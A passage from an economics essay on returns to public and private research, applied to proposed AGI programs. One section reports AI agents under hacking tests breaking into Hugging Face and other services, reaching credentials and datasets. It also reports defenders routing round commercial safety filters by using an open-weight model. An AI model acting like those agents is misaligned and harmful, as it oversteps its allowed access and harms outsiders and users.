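extra private dollars per public dollar = 0.518 × private research / public research.

The average ratio of private to public research spending in the data is roughly 12 to 1, which gives $6 of extra private spending for each extra public dollar. In American aerospace, which depends heavily on defense money, companies spent $5.3 billion of their own on research in 2002 and the government paid for $4.3 billion, so the same formula gives only 64 cents. In France, each extra euro of public money led the firm that received it to spend about 85 cents more of its own.

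Companies may also have done more research because they expected military orders. After the September 11 attacks, for example, an aircraft maker might have expected the Pentagon to buy more planes and increased its research even without a research contract. The economists tested whether other military purchases and military payrolls predicted private research. Neither did, which suggests that the research money itself mattered, although they could not completely rule out an effect from expected demand.

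More private research is not in itself a public benefit, because somebody has to pay for it. If one public dollar brings in six private ones, the benefits have to cover all seven. The estimated effects on productivity are less impressive than those on research spending. In the OECD data, an extra dollar of research, public or private, raised output in the same industry by about 10 cents a year. American spending on defense research rose from 0.45 to 0.60 percent of national output between 2001 and 2004, which added only an estimated 0.005 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity. The French data were too weak to support a similar estimate.

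These figures leave out gains in other industries, gains that take many years to appear, and some benefits abroad. When a government paid for more research in, say, its chemical industry, chemical companies in similar or nearby countries generally did more research too. More private research in one country either had no effect on research by companies elsewhere or reduced it. This difference may exist because governments often require publication or pay for more basic work, but Moretti and his coauthors did not test that explanation.

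### Civilian and military budgets since 1947

The estimate of 140 to 210 percent for nondefense research, mentioned earlier, comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). Andrew Fieldhouse of Texas A&M University and Karel Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas revised the paper in December 2025. They looked for gains across American business, not just in the industries that received the money.

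They collected the research budgets of the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation for 1947 to 2019, and found 257 large changes. For each one, they read budget documents, committee reports and news coverage to learn why Congress had acted. They excluded 46 changes that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for NIH in the 2009 stimulus. Congress made the rest for other reasons, such as building missiles, reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. The economists then tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each change, adjusting for factors including the business cycle, private research and the stock prices of high-tech companies.

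"The Returns to Government R&D" measures research as capital, the accumulated stock of past research minus the part that has lost its value. When a rise in nondefense budgets increased the government's total research capital by 1 percent, productivity did not change for several years, then rose slowly to about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. The timing of other changes was plausible. Valuable patents increased before productivity did, and the number of new doctorates in science and engineering rose after seven or eight years, roughly the time it takes to start a program and finish a degree.

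Increases in defense budgets did not show the same pattern. Productivity rose somewhat between two and eight years afterward, then fell back, though the later decline was mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Patents and doctorates did not show the same gains either.

The estimates are too imprecise to show that defense research is worthless. In one version of the calculation, its estimated effect was −0.01, with a margin of error from −0.22 to 0.39. The top of that range is almost four times the civilian estimate from the same equation. Fieldhouse and Mertens call their defense results inconclusive and suggest that military research may take longer than 15 years to benefit civilians.

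### Turning an elasticity into a yearly return

An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 percent change in another. The 0.2 percent gain in productivity is too high to use directly, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and utilities after nondefense research budgets rose. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the likely effect of this construction, which lowered the elasticity to about 0.11 for all government research capital. Nondefense research makes up about half of that capital, so its elasticity is about 0.06.

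The social return is the yearly gain to the whole economy from a dollar of research capital, including spillovers. To calculate it, one divides the elasticity by research capital as a share of output. From the late 1940s to 2021, nondefense research capital averaged 3.9 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), so

return = 0.06 / 0.039 = 1.54, or about 150 percent a year.

In an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, nondefense research capital would be $39 billion. Increasing that capital by 1 percent would cost $0.39 billion and raise output by 0.06 percent, or $0.6 billion a year. That is an annual return of $1.54 for each added dollar.

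The gain from a dollar spent once on research shrinks each year, because research capital loses about 16 percent of its value annually. The gain would be $1.54 in the first year, 77 cents in the fifth and 32 cents in the tenth. Keeping it at $1.54 requires spending another 16 cents a year, so the return after this upkeep is about 138 percent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate is slightly higher, at 171 percent before upkeep. They also convert it into a benefit-cost ratio, using a discount rate of 7 percent. At that rate, receiving $1.71 a year forever is worth $24.43 today. The cost is the original dollar plus 16 cents a year for upkeep, which together have a present value of $3.29, so each dollar of cost returns $7.43 in benefits. This is close to Midwest's 7 to 1, but the method is much better, because Fieldhouse and Mertens observed what happened to productivity after budgets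 changed.

The result still depends on debatable choices. The economists measured productivity in business but assumed that the rest of the economy, including government, gained as much. If it gained less, the return is lower. The rate at which research loses value is also hard to know, and different assumptions about it produced elasticities from 0.09 to 0.18 instead of 0.11. Even half the published return would be far above the roughly 12 percent that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for public infrastructure.

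### NASA's part in the national estimate

When nondefense research budgets rose, NASA received by far the largest share of the added money. But *Moonshot* finds that NASA's contractors grew without becoming more productive, and that their neighbors gained little. If NASA produced so few spillovers, the high average return on that money is surprising.

Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their analysis twice, once without NASA's budget changes and once with only those changes. The *Online Appendix to The Returns to Government R&D* (2023) gives the details.

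| Budget changes used | Highest gain in productivity | Timing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nondefense agencies | About 0.2 percent | Mostly after 8 years | Best |
| All except NASA | About 0.2 percent | Sooner | Worst |
| NASA only | About 0.2 percent | Later | In between |

Each gain is for a 1 percent increase in the government's total research capital. The other agencies produced a similar gain without NASA, so the high average does not depend on it. Medical and basic research could therefore have a large return even if Apollo contributed little.

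The row for NASA alone and Kantor and Whalley's results could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. National data can detect gains that reached every county equally, and they cover research at universities and NASA's own centers, which *Moonshot* left out. The late arrival of NASA's gains in the national data is a less convincing explanation, because Kantor and Whalley followed the contractors until 1992, long enough to see those gains.

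Like Chase's study, the national estimate may also include gains that NASA did not cause, because the country was expanding its universities and building interstate highways in the same years. Fieldhouse and Mertens adjusted for many such influences, but they could not check the result against a second moon program because there was only one. When they left out five-year periods around the late 1950s and early 1960s, even their estimate for all nondefense agencies became only marginally significant.

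They do not calculate a separate rate of return for NASA or any other agency, but they cite research by Andrea Gazzani and colleagues on government-funded patents owned by private companies. That research found the largest spillovers from NIH and the National Science Foundation, followed by the Energy Department and NASA. The national data make it plausible that space research helped the whole economy, but are too weak to justify quoting 150 percent as the return on Apollo.

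### War spending and long-run growth

Fieldhouse and Mertens's data begin after the Second World War, so they miss the Manhattan Project and the largest military buildup in American history. *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (2025), by Antolin-Diaz and Surico, economists at London Business School, uses data going back to 1890. It uses a record of news about future military spending, such as the outbreak of a war, to estimate what happened to the economy over the next 15 years.

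Antolin-Diaz and Surico found that after a military buildup, each extra dollar of government spending at first raised output by about a dollar. This ratio, the fiscal multiplier, then dropped below 1 for several years, rose above 1 after about eight, and reached 1.7 to 2 after 15. Productivity also rose in the long run. They attribute these long-run gains to research. A buildup raised many kinds of government spending at first, but ten years later only research spending was still clearly higher. They looked separately at sudden increases in public research, most of which had little to do with wars, and found even larger and longer-lasting gains in output.

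In one version, the central estimate after 15 years is a multiplier of 1.77. This compares the growth in output with all the added government spending, including soldiers' pay and ammunition, so it is not a 177 percent return on research. Output also includes whatever the government buys. If the government spends an extra $100 billion on the military and output rises by $177 billion, $100 billion of that is the military's own purchases and $77 billion is everything else. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.66, so a multiplier near 1, which would mean no gain for the rest of the economy, is still quite plausible.

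The long-run result depends on a few very large wars. Leaving out any one of 12 clusters of military events does not change it, and neither does leaving out any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War. But when Antolin-Diaz and Surico left out all three, the long-run effects on output and productivity became small and statistically insignificant. They infer that any one of these wars is enough to reveal a lasting effect. Smaller buildups may also have no lasting effect, or one too small to detect in 125 years of data, which contain only about eight separate 15-year periods.

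*America, Jump-Started* (2023), by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, examines the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to invent for the military during the Second World War. Gross and Sampat compared places and technologies by how much of this work they had received. Places that had received more became larger centers of invention after the war, with lasting growth in patents and high-tech jobs, and the effects were still visible in the 1970s.

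This is good evidence that a crash program can change what a country invents and where, but weaker evidence that it increases the national total of inventions, since a growing cluster may attract inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. An increase in patents also doesn't necessarily mean an increase in productivity.

### Why the answers differ

These economists used different measures of success, and only some of their results truly conflict.

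| Study | Research or spending covered | Outcome | Time allowed | Result for defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | OECD industries and French firms, since the 1980s | Private research, and productivity in the same industry | About a year | More private research and a small productivity gain |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US research budgets, 1947–2019 | Productivity of all US business | Up to 15 years | Inconclusive |
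| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | US military spending, 1890–2015 | National output and productivity | Up to 15 years | A long-run gain that depends on large wars |
| Gross and Sampat | US research in the Second World War | Patents and local high-tech growth | Decades | Lasting growth of technology clusters |

Much of the apparent conflict over private research comes from measuring it at different times. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that each defense dollar added 85 cents of private research capital after about five years, but private research capital later fell to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. An economist who looked only at the year after the spending would see the increase and miss the reversal. Civilian budgets added less private research capital, at most 20 cents per dollar, but productivity gained more. The amount of private research a program attracts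 is therefore a poor guide to its benefits.

The type of research also matters. At the peak of a typical increase in nondefense budgets, up to 32 cents of each added dollar went to basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind. In defense budgets, up to 66 cents went to development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products. A drug company is less likely to benefit from work on a fighter jet's landing gear than from a discovery in chemistry. Secrecy may also limit what outsiders can learn from defense research.

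The long-run gain from war spending is harder to reconcile with the weak results for defense research since 1947. One explanation is that the world wars mobilized scientists on a scale that later buildups did not. Fieldhouse and Mertens think wartime research may have contributed to the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s. Another explanation is that military emergencies lead governments to spend more on civilian science. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957, for example, alarmed American military planners and led to the creation of NASA. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, a dollar of added defense research capital came with up to 93 cents of added nondefense research capital. Antolin-Diaz and Surico do not separate defense research from civilian research, so some of the growth they found after military buildups may have come from civilian research.

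The evidence of returns is strongest for civilian research as a whole. Defense research has produced some very large benefits, including the internet and GPS, and it often leads companies to do more research, at least for a while. But nobody has reliably measured its average return to the American economy since the Second World War.

### Using an average to judge a new program

The return of $7.43 per dollar is an average over seven decades of civilian research, from cancer studies to particle physics. A backer of the proposed AGI program could multiply it by Chessen and Martell's cost of roughly $100 billion a year and promise $743 billion of benefits for each year of spending, but that would assume the program matches the average.

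Returns on individual programs can differ enormously from such an average. If nine programs of equal size return nothing and the tenth returns 1,500 percent, the average return is 150 percent. A government that funds many kinds of research can reasonably hope to earn something near the average, but it cannot count on that if it puts the same money into one program.

The return also falls as research capital grows relative to output. If the elasticity stays at 0.06, doubling nondefense research capital from 3.9 to 7.8 percent of output lowers the return on the next dollar from 154 percent to 77 percent. A $100 billion-a-year program would be large enough for this to matter. It might also have to compete for a limited number of AI researchers, in which case some of the money would raise salaries without producing more research.

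For work that AI companies pay for themselves, the return on private research is a better starting point. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an estimate of 55 percent by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen. They get almost the same figure from another study if they assume that defense research returned nothing. At the discount and depreciation rates used above, a 55 percent return amounts to about $2.40 per dollar spent. That includes what the company itself earns, so only part of it is a spillover.

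The choice of average changes the forecast more than any refinement of the arithmetic could:

| If the AGI program resembles | Benefits from $100 billion of research |
|---|---|
| Average nondefense research | $743 billion |
| Average private research | About $240 billion, including the companies' own gains |
| Average defense research since 1947 | Unknown, and possibly nothing |

None of these is a forecast for AI, since the data are almost entirely about other technologies. Backers who cite the high return in the first row would have to show that their program would do the kind of work that earned it, such as basic research at universities and training new scientists. A program that spent most of its money developing one system for the government would look more like the last row.

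## Subtracting displaced research, forgone uses of money and harm to outsiders

An estimate of everything a program produced gives its gross benefit. The net benefit is that amount minus both what the same people and money would have produced elsewhere and any harm the program did to outsiders.

### Paying more for the same scientists

Most research money goes to salaries, and a country can't train many more scientists in a year or two. When a government suddenly spends more on research, part of the money raises the pay of people who would have been doing research anyway. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wage survey data to show that this happened in the United States. Pay rose most for scientists in defense-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, points out that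 civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raises, which makes it less likely that pay was rising for all engineers.

The split between pay and people depends on how quickly new researchers appear. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows by *e* percent for each 1 percent rise in pay. If total spending on their salaries grows by *g* percent, then, for small changes,

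growth in researchers = *g* × *e* / (1 + *e*).

If *e* is 0.5, a 10 percent larger budget buys only about 3.3 percent more researchers, and the other 6.7 percent goes to higher pay. If *e* is 2, the proportions are reversed.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. A promised benefit of $10 billion would then be about $7 billion or $8 billion. This correction applies to estimates that treat spending as a measure of the research done. It does not apply to Fieldhouse and Mertens's return on civilian research, which is based on observed productivity, because money that only raised salaries would already have lowered their estimate.

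Higher pay benefits the scientists who receive it, and over time it may persuade more students to enter the field. But everyone else loses the research that other employers can no longer afford. Goolsbee, quoted by Postrel, gives the example of computer makers who received no federal money but had to pay their engineers more because the government was funding electrical engineering.

This seems to contradict the evidence that defense research leads companies to do more research of their own. The abstract of an early version of that study, reprinted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, attributes the increase to more people working in research, "not just higher labor costs". Both findings could be right, because an industry that receives public money can expand by hiring from industries that don't.

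Displacement can also fade with time. In *Breaking Down the US Employment Multiplier Using Micro-Level Data*, Briganti, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) studied how employment in American metropolitan areas changed when defense contracts increased. At first, firms without contracts employed fewer people than they otherwise would have, but by the third year these firms accounted for about half of the area's job gains. Each job lasting a year cost about $290,000, compared with estimates of $25,000 to $125,000 for the 2009 stimulus. Briganti and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects the high salaries of skilled defense workers. A program that hires AI researchers would presumably have the same problem.

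### Who builds AI models now

Companies do most of the bidding for AI researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them on their own, universities built one, and five were joint projects. Universities used to build more of these models. Stanford and Tsinghua have each produced 26 since 2014.

This pattern could have arisen because companies hired away the universities' best people, or because the researchers stayed but couldn't afford the computers. The report's migration figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they track moves between countries, not employers. A better test would follow researchers who left universities and compare their work with that of similar colleagues who stayed. The result might even favor the companies, since researchers with more computing power may discover more.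 But the public would lose if the companies kept those discoveries secret or if students missed out on good teachers.

Recruiting abroad is the quickest way for a country to get more researchers, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with a drop of 80 percent in the latest year alone. The value of *e* in the formula above has probably fallen, so a large new American program would have to spend more of its money on higher pay to outbid employers at home.

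### What else the money could have bought

The opportunity cost of a program is the value of the best alternative use of the same money and people. Carl Sagan raised this point when he said that developing an appliance directly is cheaper than going to the moon. Scientists had said much the same about Apollo two decades earlier.

*Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the moon landings, describes scientists' objections to Apollo. In April 1963 Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, wrote that unmanned probes could collect more and better data for about 1 percent of the cost. He didn't think spinoffs, then called "technological fallout", could justify the difference. Other scientists complained that the space program was luring talented young people away from more useful research. When a Senate committee asked for scientists' views that June, Warren Weaver of the Alfred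 P. Sloan Foundation sent a list of what $30 billion, his estimate of Apollo's cost, would buy instead. That sum would give every American teacher a 10 percent raise for ten years, build ten medical schools, endow universities in 53 poorer countries and train 50,000 new scientists and engineers to doctoral level, with money left over.

Weaver budgeted $4,000 a year per doctoral student for seven years, so the 50,000 scholarships would have cost $1.4 billion, less than 5 percent of his total. Chessen and Martell count scholarships among the benefits of Apollo, but a government can pay for scholarships without a moon program.

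The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made the broadest case against Apollo in *The Moon-Doggle* (1964), arguing that its money and researchers would do more good on Earth. After the writer Charles Fishman argued that Apollo had created hundreds of thousands of jobs and prepared the way for digital technology, Etzioni replied in The National Interest's *The Apollo Project Question No One Dares Ask* (2019). He said he had never denied such benefits, and had written in 1964 that even burning $50 billion would produce some heat and light. But he argued that missions on Earth should have spillovers too.

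Etzioni's reply shows that spillovers are a reason to choose one mission over another only if that mission's spillovers would be greater. But he didn't show that his own priorities would have produced greater spillovers. NASA and the Air Force needed light, reliable electronics and paid high prices for early chips. A program to rebuild cities would have had spillovers too, but it probably wouldn't have bought many integrated circuits in 1963.

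Conversable Economist's *How much does federal R&D pay off* (2026) summarizes a Congressional Budget Office working paper that provides a rough standard for comparison. The working paper estimates the effect of spending an extra $30 billion a year on federal research for ten years. Over 30 years, each dollar would add an estimated $3.57 to GDP in present value if the government borrowed the money, or $3.82 if the spending didn't add to the deficit. A program that promised $2 of extra output per dollar would be worth more than it cost but still be a poor choice compared with ordinary research. GDP leaves out some things people value, such as longer lives or national security, so there could be other reasons to fund a mission.

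### Whether the money would have gone there

Apollo's supporters reasonably replied that if Congress had canceled the moon landing, it would not necessarily have given Apollo's $3 billion a year to schools and medical research, which had to win votes on their own merits. It is also easier to persuade voters to support a mission with a clear goal than a plan to end poverty.

Space science, which seemed to have the most to lose, provides some support for this. In late 1962 the head of NASA's manned program wanted to move money to Apollo from the agency's other work, including science. James Webb, who ran NASA, refused. Congress authorized $617.5 million for space science in fiscal 1964 and $664.9 million in fiscal 1966, when Apollo spending was near its height. Some people thought the rest of the space program was benefiting from Apollo. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* concludes that nobody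 can prove whether science would have done better without the moon program.

How much weight the reply deserves depends on who is deciding. A legislator who can only vote for or against a mission should ask what Congress would otherwise do with the money, but an official drafting the budget can direct the money to better research and should consider that option. The reply is also weak for the Genesis Mission, because much of its $5 billion appears to come from agencies' existing research budgets, so the alternative is the research those agencies would otherwise have done.

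### When investors pay

In *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) objected to the use of public funds, but not to Boeing developing a spacecraft "on its own dime". Investors pay for most frontier AI, and they take the loss if a model fails to earn back its cost. Taxpayers give up much less than they did for Apollo, though tax breaks and higher electricity prices can pass some of the cost to the public.

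The work still uses people, chips, power and capital that others could have used. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That many H100s would cost about $430 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, excluding buildings and power. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it, or $300 billion worth, would be less than a year old. That is three times Chessen and Martell's figure for Apollo's yearly cost in today's terms, although it covers all AI computing worldwide, not just frontier models. AI data centers can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand.

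Most of the value of these forgone uses should not be subtracted from the public's benefit, because a company that pays the market price for a chip or a loan has already compensated the seller for giving up other uses of it. But the price doesn't include the benefits that displaced work would have brought to outsiders. Suppose a vaccine company would earn $1 million from a researcher's work, and outsiders would gain another $2 million from it. An AI company can hire her for slightly more than $1 million, and outsiders then lose the $2 million. The public comes out ahead only if her AI research is worth more than $2 million to outsiders.

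Chips raise a similar problem, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. In the short run, when one buyer gets more chips, another buyer, possibly a university laboratory, gets fewer. But over several years TSMC can build more factories, and large orders may make chips cheaper for everyone, as they did in the 1960s.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some harms fall on people who have no dealings with the program. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where researchers share AI models and data.

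The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. The company brought in outside investigators, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with the models that the public downloads. When its engineers tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked them, so they used a free open-weight model from a different AI program than the one that had harmed the company.

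OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had accessed four more public services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). In September, a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI and said it had diverted its own staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California sued in November. Its attorney general alleged that OpenAI had "endangered the public" (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026) and called the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

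None of this provides a dollar estimate of the harm. The best-known figure is $100 million, the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide so that the site's users could build cyber defenses. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on July 27 that OpenAI had not agreed. The request was for future protection, so the figure does not measure what the break-in cost. The nonprofit isn't seeking damages, so even a court victory would not produce an estimate. The hack was also costing OpenAI millions, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), but a company's own losses are not a spillover. If OpenAI compensated its victims, it would take on their costs without reducing the total.

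Many of the losses are too small for anyone to record. If 200,000 users each spent 15 minutes replacing tokens, and their time was worth $40 an hour, they lost $2 million between them, but none of them would ask for compensation. Other losses may go undetected. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no large-scale copying in the logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken.

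The largest cost may be the risk of a worse incident. State attorneys general have said that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products poses "an imminent risk of substantial harm", according to the Iowa Attorney General. A 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion accident costs the public an average of $500 million a year, even though nothing happens in most years. At a 0.1 percent chance, the average falls to $50 million a year, and a single break-in isn't enough evidence to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

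OpenAI's defenders could fairly argue that criminals would soon have found the same weaknesses, which Hugging Face has now fixed. But anyone who excuses a harm because a rival's model would have caused it a few months later must also subtract the benefits that the rival's model would have produced.

### From gross to net

Suppose a frontier AI program costs $10 billion, and its backers claim it will give the public $30 billion of benefits beyond what users pay. All the figures below are invented. In the first column, taxpayers fund the program, and in the second, investors fund it with $1 billion in tax breaks.

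| $ billion | Taxpayers pay | Investors pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed benefit to the public | 30 | 30 |
| Benefits that rivals would have provided anyway | −12 | −12 |
| Spillovers lost from displaced research | −3 | −3 |
| Harm to outsiders | −1 | −1 |
| Cost to taxpayers | −10 | −1 |
| Net benefit to the public | 4 | 13 |

The table leaves out the investors' own profit or loss. The largest correction is for what rivals would have done, and it is the same whether taxpayers or investors pay. The harm estimate is the least certain entry. If harm were $5 billion instead of $1 billion, the public would only break even on the taxpayer-funded program but would still gain $9 billion from the investor-funded one.

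The comparison so far assumes that taxpayers would otherwise keep their money. Suppose Congress could instead spend the $10 billion on ordinary research that would bring the public $20 billion, a net gain of $10 billion. Anyone who controls the budget would then do better to fund that research than the AI program, which has a net gain of $4 billion. For a legislator who can only vote yes or no on the AI program, the better vote depends on the chance that Congress would really fund the other research. If that chance is 40 percent, the expected gain from voting no is also $4 billion, so the legislator should support the AI program only if the chance is below 40 percent.

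## Checking whether knowledge can leave the program

The economic case for research spillovers depends on outsiders being able to learn what a program has discovered. They can do this in five main ways, which the invented example of the water purifier illustrates. The developer can publish the design of its membrane or license it to other manufacturers. An engineer who worked on the membrane can take a job with a hospital supplier. The factory that makes the material can sell an improved version to its other customers. And a competitor can buy a purifier, take it apart and copy it.

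Whoever runs a program decides what to publish and license, but has much less control over departing staff, suppliers and copying. Even a secretive program can therefore produce knowledge spillovers, although they usually take longer to reach outsiders.

### How Bell Labs spread the transistor

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Two years later the government sued to break AT&T up. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes how the lawsuit made executives reluctant to charge high prices for the invention. Some engineers also wanted other companies to work on transistors, because Bell could learn from their improvements. In 1952 the company offered its transistor patents to private firms on standard terms, for a $25,000 advance on royalties (about $245,000 today).

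A patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know, so Bell also taught people how to make transistors. More than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium that April, and over 30 companies then bought licenses. Jack Kilby, who later demonstrated the first integrated circuit, also attended. Sony was struggling to stay in business when it bought a license in 1953, and by 1957 it had brought out a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired a Bell researcher, Gordon Teal, to help it mass-produce transistors.

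Nagler and his coauthors measured the effect by comparing 72 of the patents from the Bell group that had developed the transistor with patents from other companies. Each matched patent was from the same year and field as its Bell counterpart and had been cited equally often before 1952. After the licensing began, the Bell patents received about 135 percent more citations a year from other companies than the matched patents did. Nearly half of the increase came from inventions in other fields. Young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share.

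The 1956 settlement of the lawsuit cut the royalties on these patents to zero, but citations did not rise any further, so access seems to have mattered more than price. Companies that had attended Bell's symposia increased their follow-on work the most proportionally, but most of the total increase came from inventors who had not attended. This suggests that the training helped, but that many people could use the patents without it.

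The licenses had no such effect in telecommunications, where AT&T still kept competitors out. Outsiders need a market where they can use what they have learned. The study also can't establish whether licensing produced more inventions or the same ones sooner, and a fair comparison is hard to find for something as unusual as the transistor.

Most AI companies share less knowledge with their customers than Bell did with its licensees. Bell's licensees learned how to make transistors, while a business that pays for a closed model can use it but doesn't learn how to build one.

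### What happened to secret inventions

The Second World War provides a rare test of the opposite policy. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Inventors under an order could not get a patent or appeal the order, and eventually faced up to two years in prison if they revealed the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly 1 in 25 patents filed. At their peak, the orders covered more than half the applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

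Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the date the secrecy ended to estimate how much it had reduced citations by later inventors. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, which would have been cited more often anyway, so simply comparing secret patents with others would not isolate the effect of secrecy. He therefore compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and checked whether the gap in citations changed with the length of the secrecy, which ranged from up to five years for a 1940 application to a few months for one from 1945.

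Suppose later inventors cited 55 percent of the secret patents filed in 1940 and 65 percent of comparable patents that were not secret, a gap of minus 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the figures for patents filed in 1945 were 70 and 68 percent, a gap of plus 2 points. If officials were equally selective in both years, the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents reduced the share cited by 12 percentage points.

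Gross found that, among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. He found no such effect for companies with contracts, possibly because they could ask for permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers.

The secrecy mostly delayed later research. Inventors were less likely to build on the long-secret patents for the first few years, but the difference then faded. Some companies took longer to recover. Those with a high share of secret patents tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies that had no government customer.

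Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched DuPont's catalogs for chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogs, but those from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

But the orders slowed the spread of knowledge, as officials wanted. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. The United States still issues such orders, but it applied them to only about 1 in 5,000 applications between 2005 and 2015.

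These results probably understate the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Gross left out its patents because the government kept them secret after the other secrecy orders ended. A national AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project could keep its methods secret for much longer than the typical wartime order lasted.

### What AI companies disclose

Private companies can keep secrets without a government order. The best-known measure of what AI developers reveal is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores them on 100 criteria, such as whether they describe their training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

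The fall overstates the change in behavior. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. Those four got 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. Without them, the average would have been just under 50, so they account for about half of the fall.

Some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the company published no technical report for Llama 4. Only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. IBM became more open and scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it.

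The index is also an indirect measure of knowledge spillovers, because it gives credit for information about risks, customers and environmental effects. That information is valuable to the public, but it doesn't help anyone build a better model. Training code is more useful for that. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for only four. In 2020, about as many models had fully open code as had withheld code.

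Tech companies used to be much more open about their research. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that in the 2010s they recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. After ChatGPT's success, leading companies began telling employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing.

The statistics on papers are less dramatic. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the proportion of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 percent since 2020, while other researchers have paid more attention to those still being published. In Stanford HAI's annual list of the 100 most-cited AI papers, the number written only by companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, but that count leaves out papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven papers on the 2024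 list, so industry withdrew less than the drop to six suggests.

A count of papers also can't show whether a company has published its most useful findings. A company could publish a hundred papers on evaluating chatbots and keep one important training method secret. A single release can also help many people, as Google DeepMind's free release of AlphaFold's protein predictions did.

### How long a closed company keeps its lead

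If companies publish less, outsiders have to learn in other ways. One sign of how well they manage is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI put this lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated it at less than a year on prominent tests.

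The most recent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it found that the leading open-weight models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The lag had been six to ten months in the institute's tests between January and September 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also finds no tendency for closed models to increase their lead.

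All of these estimates start from the day a closed model came out. If a company used the model internally for several months first, its real lead was longer.

A short lag is also ambiguous evidence of knowledge spillovers. Open developers may catch up by learning from the closed companies, in which case the closed companies' research is producing large spillovers. But if open developers catch up through their own discoveries, the closed companies deserve credit only for arriving a few months earlier. Backers of a closed program therefore need evidence of how open developers caught up before citing a six-month lag as proof of spillovers.

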